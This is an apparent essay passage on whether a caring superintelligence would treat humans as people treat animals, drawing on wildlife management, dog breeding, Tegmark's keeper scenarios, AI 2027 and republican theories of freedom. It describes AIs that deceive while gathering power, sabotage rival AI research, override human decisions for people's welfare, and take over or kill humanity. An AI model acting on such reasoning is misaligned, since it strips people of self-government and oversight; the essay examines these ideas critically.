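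A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter, would say that if the bred fox really does feel well, its life is going well, whatever caused the feeling. That is a good reason not to frighten it or turn it loose. But it doesn't show that breeding such foxes was right, because the breeder could have built better enclosures for ordinary foxes instead, or kept no foxes at all.

Francione can say that an animal's contentment doesn't justify its dependence if the contentment was bred into it. But he then has to explain what is wrong with a dependent life that the animal enjoys, without appealing to the animal's own wishes. He might point to the wolf's independence, but a dog shouldn't be judged by the standards of a wolf, and most dogs would be miserable living as one.

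The problem is more awkward for Donaldson and Kymlicka, because they rely on the animal's preferences. If breeders have produced dogs that want little more than to please their owners, an attentive companion will mainly discover the desire that breeding produced. Letting dogs choose their own mates would weaken the breeders' influence over several generations, but it could not show what the present dogs would have wanted without that influence.

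Health is easier to judge because we can assess it without knowing what the dog thinks of its life. A vet can measure how much air reaches a pug's lungs, and a pug with a blocked airway gets too little air even if it is cheerful. Norway's standard of a robust animal that functions well is similar, and a breed can fail it even if all its members seem happy. The standard is much less helpful for judging a healthy, obedient dog that quickly gives up on a box that is hard to open. Whether that dog has lost something valuable depends on how much independence matters in a dog's life, which we can't determine from whether the dog is content.

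## What the cases share, and how a caring superintelligence might act alike

The Siberian fox breeders changed what their animals wanted and feared, but most keepers take animals roughly as they are and decide where they may go, how many there should be and which ones breed. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Keeper's aim | Unit of care | What the keeper restricts | Whose convenience this serves | How the animals fare |
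|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger's elephants | Protecting woodland and other species | Ecosystem | Movement and, until 1994, numbers | Farmers near the park | About 30,000 now; orphans of the culls grew up without elders |
| Oostvaardersplassen grazers | Natural processes, then a landscape the public accepts | Ecosystem | Movement and, since 2018, numbers | Neighbours and the wider public | 62% died in one winter; fewer go hungry now, but managers remove healthy animals |
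| California condors | Preventing extinction | Species | Movement, during capture and treatment; breeding in zoos | Hunters who use lead ammunition | From about 22 birds to 607; lead still kills many |
| Mountain gorillas | Preventing extinction | Population | Privacy and fear of people; room to spread | Farmers, tourists and park services | Numbers have more than doubled in the Virungas; groups now fight more |
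| Zoo animals | Exhibition and a reserve population | Captive population | Movement, mates and sometimes lifespan | Visitors, and zoos short of space | Most mammal species live longer; wide-ranging carnivores pace |
| Neutered or indoor pets | A healthy companion and fewer strays | Individual pet, and sometimes wildlife | Fertility and roaming | Owners | Many probably live longer; some large dogs get joint disease |
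| Bred dogs and tame foxes | A look or temperament that people like | Breed or line | Choice of mate, and so what later animals are like | Breeders, buyers and fur farmers | Often content; many flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe |

Somebody's convenience partly shapes how the animals are treated in every row of the table, even where the keepers are most devoted. The care can still be sincere, since a vet who treats a snared gorilla in the forest has chosen a hard job. But an observer can't tell from a restriction alone whether the keeper imposed it for the animal's sake.

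### What recurs

People chose the aim in every case. They set the limit on the number of elephants in Kruger, and they changed the aim at the Oostvaardersplassen twice in 35 years. The deer there influenced the last change only because people saw how thin they looked and pitied them.

Keepers also tend to take control of movement and breeding early. The reason is partly arithmetic:

change in numbers = births − deaths + arrivals − departures

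A fence stops nearly all animals from entering or leaving. A keeper who cares about the animals also prevents deaths, with boreholes, vets or guards. If births continue as before, the population must then grow until it runs short of food or space, or until the keeper intervenes again. So protecting animals can create the need for more control. The condor programme took over breeding for the opposite reason, since its managers wanted more births.

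Control that is meant to be temporary often lasts. Zoos took in the last wild condors as an emergency measure and still need to keep a breeding flock, and habituated gorillas need daily guards. In both cases, people could not stop what they had begun without harming the animals. Kruger did stop culling, though, and Kariega took down an internal fence. Cases of continuing management are also overrepresented, because researchers have little to write about once a species recovers and needs no more help. Even the estimate that 84% of listed American species will need lasting management implies that about one in six won't.

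### When the individual counts

The cases differ most in how much a single animal matters. Kruger's rangers, the Dutch hunters and Copenhagen Zoo all killed healthy animals to protect something larger than the individual. Condor managers also care about a species, but they treat each bird as precious because there are so few. When 27 remained, each was nearly 4% of the species.

A superintelligence that valued the human species but not individual people would be in a position more like Kruger's. There are more than eight billion people, and almost any one of them could die without affecting the survival of the rest. Concern for the species would protect each person well only if people became very rare, or if the AI also cared about individuals.

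Some of the keepers' mistakes came from not knowing enough. Kruger's managers didn't foresee what orphaned bulls would do, and zoos took decades to learn why polar bears pace. A superintelligence might avoid many such errors. But better knowledge wouldn't settle a dispute about what to value, such as the one over culling Kruger's elephants.

### The argument about AI

The animal cases suggest an argument about how a caring superintelligence would treat people:

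1. The AI values human survival and welfare.
2. Some human technology could kill people on a large scale or create rival AIs.
3. Restricting that technology is the most reliable way to protect people.
4. The AI gives human self-government little weight.

If all four are true, the AI would probably restrict the technology whether or not people agreed.

**The AI cares.** The analogies assume that a superintelligence would value people. The animal cases don't support this premise, and the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it. The cases show only that keepers who care about animals may still severely restrict them.

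**Human technology is dangerous.** Animals don't build weapons, so the support for this premise has to come from facts about people. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, thinks it highly unlikely that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is as low as one in a thousand. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one such war is 1 − 0.999ⁿ over n years:

- about 10% in 100 years
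- about 63% in 1,000 years
- about 99.995% in 10,000 years

This assumes that the yearly risk never changes, which is unlikely over such a long time. Tegmark also notes that most scientists don't expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. Still, a keeper planning thousands of years ahead would have reason to act on risks that people put up with from year to year.

People who had built one superintelligence could presumably build another, and the new one might have different aims. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would want to prevent this, because a rival could interfere with whatever it was doing. A ban on building new AIs would therefore be poor evidence that the AI imposing it was kind.

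**Restriction works best.** California's lead ban offers some support for this, since a few hunters who ignore it can undo much of the good done by those who obey. An engineered plague would be a more extreme case. If one person in 100 million would release one given the means, that would be 80 people out of eight billion, and persuading 79 of them would not be enough. Taking away the means would be safer than persuasion.

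But keepers have often restricted animals when there were alternatives. Hunters could use copper bullets, cat owners could build an outdoor run, and the Dutch government could have finished the corridor to the Horsterwold. People rejected these options or were slow to adopt them because they required money, land or effort. A superintelligence could carry out far more alternatives than a park authority can. It might develop vaccines and air filters that made most plagues harmless, which would reduce its need to search laboratories.

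**Self-government counts for little.** The argument depends mostly on this premise. If the other three are true but the AI cares a great deal about people running their own affairs, it could explain the danger, offer defences and let people vote on a ban. Doctors similarly let a competent adult refuse a life-saving operation, even though they care whether the patient lives and may be sure that surgery is the best protection.

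An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weight the AI gives to self-government. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce welfare by 1,000 units, and a restriction would make the catastrophe one percentage point less likely. The restriction's expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units.

- If the AI counts the loss of self-government as 1 unit, it imposes the restriction.
- If it counts the loss as 50 units, it warns people and leaves the decision to them.

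If the restriction made the catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely, the gain would be 200 units, and the AI would impose the restriction in either case. So an AI that respected self-government might still override people to prevent the gravest dangers. Governments already forbid private citizens to build nuclear weapons, and few people feel less free because of it. An AI that gave self-government almost no weight would go much further, and might regulate diets, dangerous sports and the number of children people have.

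Keepers give little weight to what animals decide for themselves, mostly because they think animals can't weigh up such decisions. Cochrane accepts good zoos for antelopes on similar grounds, and the same reasoning would rule out zoos for people. The animal cases therefore support the premise about self-government only if a superintelligence would see a parliament much as people see a herd choosing where to graze. The condor program is slight evidence against the premise, since its managers have accepted more lead poisoning in order to have wilder birds.

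The best support for the analogy comes from how people have treated other people. Uganda evicted the Batwa, who were able to run their own lives, from forests it wanted to protect, but it did not do so out of care for them. The American officials who sterilized people in institutions are closer to the premise of a caring superintelligence, because they often claimed to be helping the patient. They could have asked their patients and listened to the answer, but many decided that such people were unfit to choose. A superintelligence could decide the same about all humans.

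### Tegmark's keepers

Tegmark sketches twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0*. In four of them a superintelligence acts as a keeper of some kind, and these four differ mainly in what the superintelligence values and how openly it rules.

The *Benevolent Dictator* wants people to flourish and has a subtle idea of what that involves, so it doesn't simply drug everyone. It ends disease and poverty and divides the Earth into sectors for art, learning, religion, wilderness, parties and so on. People are initially free to move between sectors, and every child learns that they can. The AI forbids everyone to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Each person wears a device that can watch, sedate, punish or execute them. Most people approve of the arrangement. Those who want more say in shaping society keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

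All four premises hold here, and the AI also limits births to keep the population sustainable. The zoo calculation shows why it might. If eight billion people live 80 years on average, there is room for 100 million births a year. If the AI extended the average life to 800 years and kept the population at eight billion, there would be room for only 10 million. But Tegmark points out that birth rates have fallen in Japan and Germany without AI involvement, and a superintelligence might find room for people on other planets, so people might not need a limit at all.

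The *Gatekeeper*'s one goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It begins by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves and leave superintelligence alone. If researchers try to build one anyway, it discourages them, then distracts them, and if necessary sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Otherwise it doesn't intervene, even if people are causing great suffering or dying out.

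People would probably have more freedom under the Gatekeeper than under any of Tegmark's other keepers, although it doesn't care about them. Because its goal is narrow, it has no reason to interfere with anything else, whereas the Benevolent Dictator cares about every part of human life and so has reasons to regulate all of it. A birdwatcher who only puts out seed differs in a similar way from an owner who decides when a cat eats, sleeps and goes out.

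The *Protector God* wants people to feel that their lives have meaning, so it helps only in ways that preserve their sense of being in control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that such an AI might have given Hitler a stroke in the 1930s, or might give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep. It lets some preventable suffering happen, because stopping all of it would reveal that the AI exists.

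This keeper values the feeling of self-government, though it seems to respect self-government itself. If people elected a government that the AI thought disastrous, the AI could arrange a fatal illness without anyone knowing it had overruled them. Voters under the Benevolent Dictator at least know who is in charge, so in that respect the Protector God leaves people worse off, even if they are happier.

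The *Zookeeper* preserves at least a small breeding population of humans, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It would provide food, safety and just enough variety to keep people interesting to watch. Tegmark argues that human life under this AI would be less fulfilling than it could be, since zoos aim to please people more than pandas. He adds that the same outcome could arise if programmers instructed an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. With no reason to provide more than this minimum, the AI might confine them to a huge "happiness factory" with virtual reality and drugs, then use the rest of the Earth for something else.

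*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) repeats Tegmark's short definitions of these keepers, which distinguish them partly by how people feel. Most people under the Benevolent Dictator think its rule is a good thing, while people under the Zookeeper lament their fate. Such feelings are a poor test, just as a tame fox's calm is poor evidence that its cage is good. A Zookeeper that bred or drugged people to approve of it would fit the Benevolent Dictator's description without treating them any better.

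### Human reserves and the deal dogs got

Internet forums about AI risk include both hopeful and bleak versions of the comparison. One hopeful version is the "human reserve", based on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system might learn to avoid irreversible damage to complex, finely tuned things, and so would set aside a place for people to live. One commenter who finds this plausible also raises a statistical puzzle. If humanity spends a long future in a reserve, most people who ever live will live there, so it would be surprising that we live before it. The commenter distrusts this kind of reasoning, and the puzzle would apply equally to any long human future.

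The hope depends on a rule that people haven't followed very well, since they have destroyed many complex systems they knew were irreplaceable. A rule about complex systems would also protect human society rather than each person in it, so the AI could follow it and still let many people die, as long as the society survived.

In the bleak version of the analogy, people would need extraordinary luck for a superintelligence to treat them even as well as owners treat dogs. It would make all the important decisions, play with them occasionally, and might sterilize them or put them down. With less luck, they would die out like the passenger pigeon, which people hunted to extinction. On this view, work on AI safety can at best produce a kinder owner, so people should stop before they build a superintelligence. That conclusion is reasonable if a dog's life really is the best that people could hope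 for, which depends on the unproven premise that even the kindest superintelligence would ignore human self-government.

### Breeding people

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, suggests that an AI that bred people as people bred dogs might select for obedience, specialised mental abilities, calm temperaments and bodies that use fewer resources. The AI might begin by encouraging certain couples to have children, then introduce genetic changes to protect against disease, and eventually replace natural reproduction with reproduction in laboratories.

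Selective breeding alone would be slow. It took 20 generations to make a third of the Siberian foxes very tame, and 20 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 500 years. Gene editing could be much faster, but one reader of the post points out that an AI that wanted obedient people could also simply persuade or condition them.

The AI in *Are we the Wolves now?* doesn't share human aims, but an AI that cared about human welfare could also have a motive to change people's temperaments. People who felt less fear and anger would suffer less, so it might regard the change as a kind of medicine. The post argues that it is hard to say logically what would be wrong with this, and notes that dogs are generally happier than captive wolves. But the unhappiness of captive wolves is at least as good a reason not to confine them as to turn them into dogs. Likewise, if people were miserable under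 an AI's rule, the AI could rule differently and leave their temperaments alone.

### The corgis in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario a group of forecasters published in 2025, has a more disturbing version of the same idea. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will look after everyone. By late 2029 it has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and most people think the problem of making AI safe is solved. In mid-2030 it finds people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots hunt down the survivors and scan the victims' brains for storage.

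Later the AI keeps engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like surroundings, looking at reports of the AI's achievements and excitedly approving. In the scenario, this satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose values survived in its successor.

In the corgi scenario, the humans are dead and the "corgis" are their replacements, though people sometimes cite it as a prediction that humans would become pets. The AI seems to have wanted something that people used to provide, perhaps their approval, and made a being that provides it more reliably. Breeders similarly reshaped the pug because they wanted a flat face, but they didn't kill off wolves to do it. An AI with a drive like this might keep something human-looking forever without having cared about any actual person.

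The scenario also shows that good treatment is weak evidence that a keeper cares when the keeper has a reason to seem kind. Consensus-1 behaves kindly while it gathers power, and people trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. A truly caring AI would behave the same way, so the good years would have given people little evidence of which kind of AI they had.

### The Shepherd Test

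Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, want to test how a powerful AI treats weaker beings. The three researchers, who work at IBM, call their proposal the Shepherd Test, after someone who feeds a flock, guards it and sometimes culls it. It has four components:

- care, such as teaching or protecting the weaker being
- control, meaning that the AI influences the weaker being for its own ends
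- instrumental use, even at a cost to the weaker being's freedom or existence
- ethical justification, meaning that the AI can give moral reasons for what it does

The paper suggests trying this in simulations or in a home. In the home version, a household robot would live with a clumsy cleaning robot, a toy that breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. Its designers would reward it only for keeping the house clean, safe and efficient, then watch whether it helped the others, used them or shut them down, and ask it why. The paper reports no experiments.

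The formal version scores an AI from 0 to 1 on four quantities and passes it if every score reaches a threshold. The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation must all be far above 0.5, while the threshold for care lies between two limits that the paper leaves open. With invented numbers:

| | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
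| AI that farms people but treats them fairly well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Passes |
| AI that helps people and otherwise leaves them alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Fails |

The paper's formal test conflicts with its introduction. According to the introduction, an AI that passes would recognise the danger of "domesticating" people and avoid it, but the test requires strong control and would fail an AI that held back. The test also replaces ethical justification, the one component that might have resolved the conflict, with self-preservation.

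Bouneffouf and colleagues could reply that the test measures how powerful and socially capable an AI has become, and that passing is a warning sign. They do call the threshold potentially dangerous in their abstract. But they also propose certifying AIs as "Shepherd-compliant", which would make no sense if passing were a reason for alarm. Warning and certification need separate tests, one for whether an AI could dominate weaker beings and another for whether it would refrain.

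Even with ethical justification restored, the test would measure only whether the AI could give reasons. Kruger's managers could also give reasons for their limit on elephant numbers, though scientists later rejected the figure. A superintelligence could probably defend almost anything it did with arguments people found hard to answer. A better guide to how much it respected people would be whether they could refuse, and what would happen if they did.

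### Who decides what to preserve

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which people do most of the preserving themselves. The group recommends this future rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By 2036, robots have filled special industrial zones with mines and factories, many people have moved to new tower complexes, and the remaining 99% of the world consists of historic and nature preserves. Paris, New York and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025.

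*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a forum post from 2026, asks how this happens and who chose it. If people drift away to the towers, nobody will repair the roofs in the old towns or maintain the paths in Yosemite, and the preserves will decay. If someone plans the preserves, they have to decide whose neighbourhood becomes an industrial site and what to do about residents who refuse to leave. A market wouldn't make the choice neutral either, because the richest communities could pay to preserve their own version of history.

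How a preserve is run would also depend on its purpose. Managers who wanted tourists would build hotels and roads, while managers who wanted clean air or untouched wilderness would keep both out. A reader of the post replies that the word "preserve" may mean very little here, since planning rules already keep most towns from changing quickly. On that reading, nobody would have to be evicted, and Paris would stay as it is while factories grew elsewhere. This is the more natural reading of a scenario in which most of the world is a preserve, but it doesn't explain who would pay for the upkeep.

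Because the preserves come before superintelligence, people could still argue about all this, vote and sue. They might also treat one another badly, as Uganda treated the Batwa. A superintelligence that inherited the preserves would also inherit earlier decisions about what was worth keeping, and it could enforce them far more thoroughly than any park authority.

A superintelligence looking after Paris would act very differently depending on whether it had learned to value the city or the people living there. Suppose a resident wanted to knock down an old street and build something ugly but useful. An AI that cared about the city as it looked in 2025 would stop her to preserve that look, which is much the same reason a breeder keeps a bulldog's face flat. If the AI cared about the residents instead, it might warn her that she would miss the street, and leave the decision to her and her neighbours.

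## Whether a kind keeper can leave anyone free

An AI that let the resident of Paris decide about her street could still have stopped her. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this power would be enough to make her unfree, and that a superintelligence that cared about people would be their master even if it never interfered. He discusses Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets if the people were lucky, and objects to a life in which people need that luck.

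### Freedom as non-domination

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a conception of social freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit distinguishes it from free will and from the self-mastery that a weak-willed person lacks.

Pettit's original definition, from 1997, has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that it has:

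- the capacity to interfere
- on an arbitrary basis
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference includes force, penalties, threats and deception. It is arbitrary if the stronger party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to be guided by the weaker party's interests as the weaker party judges them. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Frank Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it.

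The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he acts only by the master's permission. Someone can also interfere without dominating. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. If he asks tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on the man's own terms, and so doesn't dominate him. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the theory to present-day AI and contrasts it with Isaiah Berlin's "negative liberty", the absence of restraints on what a person does.

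A state can therefore restrict its citizens without dominating them if they control it. They must be able to challenge its decisions effectively through elections, courts and protest, and to resist it as a last resort. Pettit's rough guide to whether people have enough protection is the "eyeball test", which they pass if they can look others in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire.

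### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow reasons that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over their choices. A superintelligence would have such power, because it could defeat any attempt to limit it. People living alongside one would therefore not be free, however well it treated them. He concludes that anyone who expects AI research to produce a superintelligence has a strong reason to stop that research.

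Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a dictator even if it interfered only for people's good. Perhaps the AI could ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he points out that a government must also lose its power if the citizens remain unconvinced, and that they can ultimately overthrow it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

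Sparrow gives a similar answer about an AI that would never want to harm people. It could still harm them if it wanted to, and on the republican view that power is enough for domination. He admits that a ruler guaranteed never to want to do harm pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

He concedes that human freedom would survive if the AI's design made it impossible for the AI ever to want to act against human interests. But he doubts that such a machine would be a genuine agent, or that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers made about what people's interests are.

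### Following people's judgements

If an AI reliably followed people's own judgements only because it wanted to, its power would still be arbitrary by Pettit's definition, since nothing would force it to continue. It would be like a master who always asks for the slave's opinion and acts on it.

Pettit allows that an internal barrier, such as a phobia, can remove a person's power to interfere if it is truly disabling. Someone with a paralysing fear of water can't choose to swim out and overturn a boat. An AI built to be unable to override a human decision would be in the same position, so Sparrow's concession fits Pettit's theory.

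But Sparrow concedes too much when he describes the barrier as an inability to act against human interests. An AI that could act only in people's interests, but decided for itself what those were, might ban motorcycles and wine. Pettit calls this paternalism and counts it as domination. To leave people free, the AI would have to be unable to override their decisions, including harmful ones. It would then be much less useful as a keeper, because it could not take a dangerous technology away from people who had decided to keep it.

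Sparrow's doubt about agency is his weakest point. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun but are still agents. The practical doubt is more serious. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself, so its designers would also have to make it unable to want to remove the barrier.

Sparrow also argues that people would fail the eyeball test because they could never be a superintelligence's equals. The inequality that matters here is of power, not intelligence, since a citizen can look a much cleverer neighbour in the eye if the law protects them both. People could also fail the test without feeling afraid, because it depends on whether they have reason to be. After a century of good treatment they might be as relaxed as the Siberian foxes, even though the AI could still do as it liked with them.

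### An AI that grants every request

Suppose an AI runs the farms, hospitals and railways. A woman asks it for ten things a day for 50 years, and it grants every request, though it could have refused any of them.

If freedom is only the absence of actual interference, she has been entirely free in these choices, but on Pettit's view she has been free in none of them, because each depended on the AI's continued willingness. Having other ways to get a boat would protect her only if the AI couldn't block them. A neighbour who won't lend her a boat leaves her free to build one, but a superintelligence could also stop her from building it.

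Now suppose people could set up an appeals court that the AI could not defy. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the AI has a 0.1% chance of becoming unwilling to grant her requests. The court would make an unwilling AI grant 90% of them, but it would also mistakenly block 1% of her requests even when the AI was willing.

| | Requests granted if the AI is willing | Requests granted if it is unwilling | Expected share granted |
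|---|---|---|---|
| No court | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Court | 99% | 90% | 0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 90% ≈ 99.0% |

Someone who cares only about how often she is likely to get her way would do without the court. Pettit would want it, because without it people would have no protection if the AI's preferences changed. Lovett and Pettit hold that people need protection against possible changes in a powerful party's preferences, however improbable.

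The two views differ here only because the AI is so trustworthy. If the chance that it would become unwilling were above about 1.1%, the court would also increase the expected share of requests granted. Until people had very good evidence that an AI was more reliable than that, the court would be the better choice under both views.

### Simpson's objection

The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), objects that if Pettit were right, nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave single-handedly, but any two together are. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate the slave, who depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep them happy.

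Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, because enough neighbours acting together could overpower anyone. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called Untouchables, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Villagers might once have attacked him for this. Now they all reject the caste system, and he draws water without thinking about danger. But on Pettit's theory, the change in the villagers' convictions can't make him free, because together they could still overpower him.

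Simpson thinks Pettit can't avoid this objection by denying that unorganised people have such power, because Pettit relies on that power to explain how citizens control the state. If citizens can join together against a government, they can also join together against any one citizen. If they can't, the government dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with depending on other people's virtue.

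This would be a serious problem for Sparrow. A superintelligence couldn't take away a freedom that nobody had. And if people can be free while relying on their neighbours' virtue, perhaps they could also be free while relying on an AI's.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group of people has the power to interfere only if its members are ready to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of these residents could overpower her, but only if both wanted to, each knew the other did, and they shared a plan, such as where to meet. Would-be muggers rarely know who else is willing, and it is risky to ask. So random pairs of residents don't dominate her, though an organised gang might.

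They contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. If the white customers all knew that they would support anyone who ordered a Black customer to leave, they dominated that customer even if nobody said anything. Citizens of a healthy democracy, Lovett and Pettit argue, can be ready to resist an unconstitutional government without being ready to attack a random individual, because the norms that make them willing to resist would also make them condemn such an attack.

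This works well for the jogger but less well for three masters who know one another. Lovett and Pettit accept that those masters might organise very easily, which would give the slave good reason to fear them. They call this a risk of future domination and deny that the masters already dominate him. The slave seems to have little reason to care about the difference. Simpson continued the exchange in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). Moen later judged, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

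### An AI that no coalition could check

Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson is that the jogger is safe because her neighbours would have trouble organising. That difficulty wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence, because a single AI could act alone. Even if it ran as thousands of copies, they could probably agree on a plan much faster than people could. The reply therefore supports Sparrow's argument, since it explains why an AI could dominate people even if a crowd of strangers doesn't.

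Their account of how citizens control a government also fails when applied to a superintelligent AI. Suppose everyone on Earth were willing to resist the AI, knew that the others were willing, and had a plan. They would meet all the conditions for acting together but could still lose, because the AI might have foreseen the plan and prepared for it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override a decision isn't enough if the people who hold it can't use it in practice. Legislators can change the mandates of independent central banks, and occasionally do. Republican theorists normally respond to a dominating institution by proposing to reform it, perhaps by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no institutional flaw to reform. The paper concludes that Pettit's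 theory doesn't explain how people could contest the decisions of an agent that greatly outperforms them, and that extending it will probably take new theoretical work.

Some republicans accept protection by a third party that sides with the weaker one. A second superintelligence might protect people from the first. But people would be safe only as long as the two didn't join forces, so they would be in much the same position as Simpson's slave.

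Simpson's alternative, relying on virtue, is also riskier with one AI than with many people. Suppose each of the three masters has an independent 1% chance of turning cruel. The chance that at least two turn cruel is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%. With one all-powerful master it is 1%, more than 30 times as high. Real people influence one another, as mobs show, so the true difference would be smaller. But trusting one superintelligence would still mean depending entirely on a single mind that is much less familiar than a neighbour's.

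### Freedom as being left alone

Many philosophers deny that a power nobody uses can make people unfree. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter and Shnayderman (2019) criticise a related theory on which the mere possibility of constraint makes people unfree. They argue that unfreedom would then be everywhere, and contrast this theory with the liberal focus on how probable constraints are.

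Simpson discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who has overwhelming strength but spends its time foraging and meditating alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the people nearby without making them any less free. Simpson observes that republicans needn't worry much about this example, because there are no such giants, and a state might be able to restrain one. A superintelligence, however, could be too powerful for any state to restrain.

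If Kramer is right, people's freedom under a superintelligence would depend on what it did. They would be much freer under Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which only blocks rival superintelligences, than under his Benevolent Dictator. An AI that only stopped people from coercing one another might even leave them freer than they are now.

Critics of Pettit argue instead that what is wrong with having a kindly master is subordination. A slave who knows his master will never interfere has no need to flatter him, but still has a lower status. This is close to Butler's complaint in *Erewhon* about people's lower rank. If so, Sparrow could be right that people should not want to be pets, even if he was wrong to say that every pet is unfree.

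### Giving up freedom for welfare

Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to accept life as an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. An end to most disease could well qualify. A woman dying of cancer at 30 is about to lose every choice she would have made later, though no one is dominating her. An AI that cured her might give her 50 more years of choices, but it would also be her master. If she had no other hope of a cure, it would be hard to tell her to refuse for the sake of her freedom.

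Republican theorists disagree about such trades. According to the exchange that includes *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, Pettit gives non-domination strict priority over other political values, while Lovett cautiously retreats from that position.

Luck argues that people shouldn't want as much freedom as possible. He points out that God, too, would have uncontrolled power over everyone, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should hope there is no God. Luck prefers what he calls optimal freedom, in which a ruler leaves people as free as it can but is able to interfere when that is right. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. Luck thinks an AI that could act against human interests would be better than one that couldn't, because it would stop this destruction.

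The example shows that someone should be able to stop a massacre, but not that people should accept a master for their own good, because it concerns protecting others from people. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who need some uncontrolled power over their children to raise them with care and intimacy. But children grow up, and until then relatives and courts can watch over their parents. Luck acknowledges that adults aren't vulnerable as children are, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. The God in his comparison is perfectly good by definition, but people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic even if people understand how the AI works, and worse if they don't.

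Luck illustrates the stakes with a flight whose best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Nobody would need to know the odds of a crash to decide against boarding. But a passenger fleeing a war might board anyway, so the decision also depends on what would happen to those who stayed behind. If AIs weak enough for people to control could cure most diseases, patients could get much of the benefit without a master. The case for accepting a superintelligence would be stronger if only it could provide those cures, but the decision might be permanent. The man with the drinks cabinet gets his key back a day after he asks for it, but if people handed their hospitals to a superintelligence and later asked for them back, the AI would decide whether to return them.

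## Where the comparison with animals misleads

Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether people should accept a superintelligence as a master, but both discuss one that means well. The way people treat animals is poor evidence that a superintelligence would mean well. People also differ from animals in ways that could lead even a well-meaning superintelligence to control them much less than a park authority controls elephants, or in some respects more.

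*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) treats human relations with animals as only a partial analogy for a superintelligence's relations with people. It also considers aliens and bio-engineered super-humans as possible analogies. Writers may keep returning to animals because nobody has encountered either of these.

### Where the keeper's care would come from

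In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that a superintelligence would protect people as conservationists protect nature. Their main reason is that they expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own. They see the human wish to preserve nature as a quirk that people could easily have lacked, and that a very different mind would have no particular reason to share.

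Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI that wanted to preserve people might treat them badly. People campaign for pandas but give the giant earwig little attention, and many would happily wipe out malaria mosquitoes. People might also change the species they preserved. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat their way out. With better technology, people might alter the flies so that the larvae numbed their host or grew in plants instead. An AI might likewise preserve people but remove something it found abhorrent, such as music or loneliness.

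The California condor, a bald vulture that eats carrion, is a partial exception to the point that people favor appealing animals such as pandas. But the condor is also very large, and no earwig species has received comparable help.

The screwworm example supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. People would alter the fly because it tortures other animals, so the closest parallel is an AI that altered people to stop them from hurting others, perhaps by removing their taste for meat. An AI that removed music would need another motive. The pug is a better parallel for that case, because breeders changed its face simply to suit their own taste.

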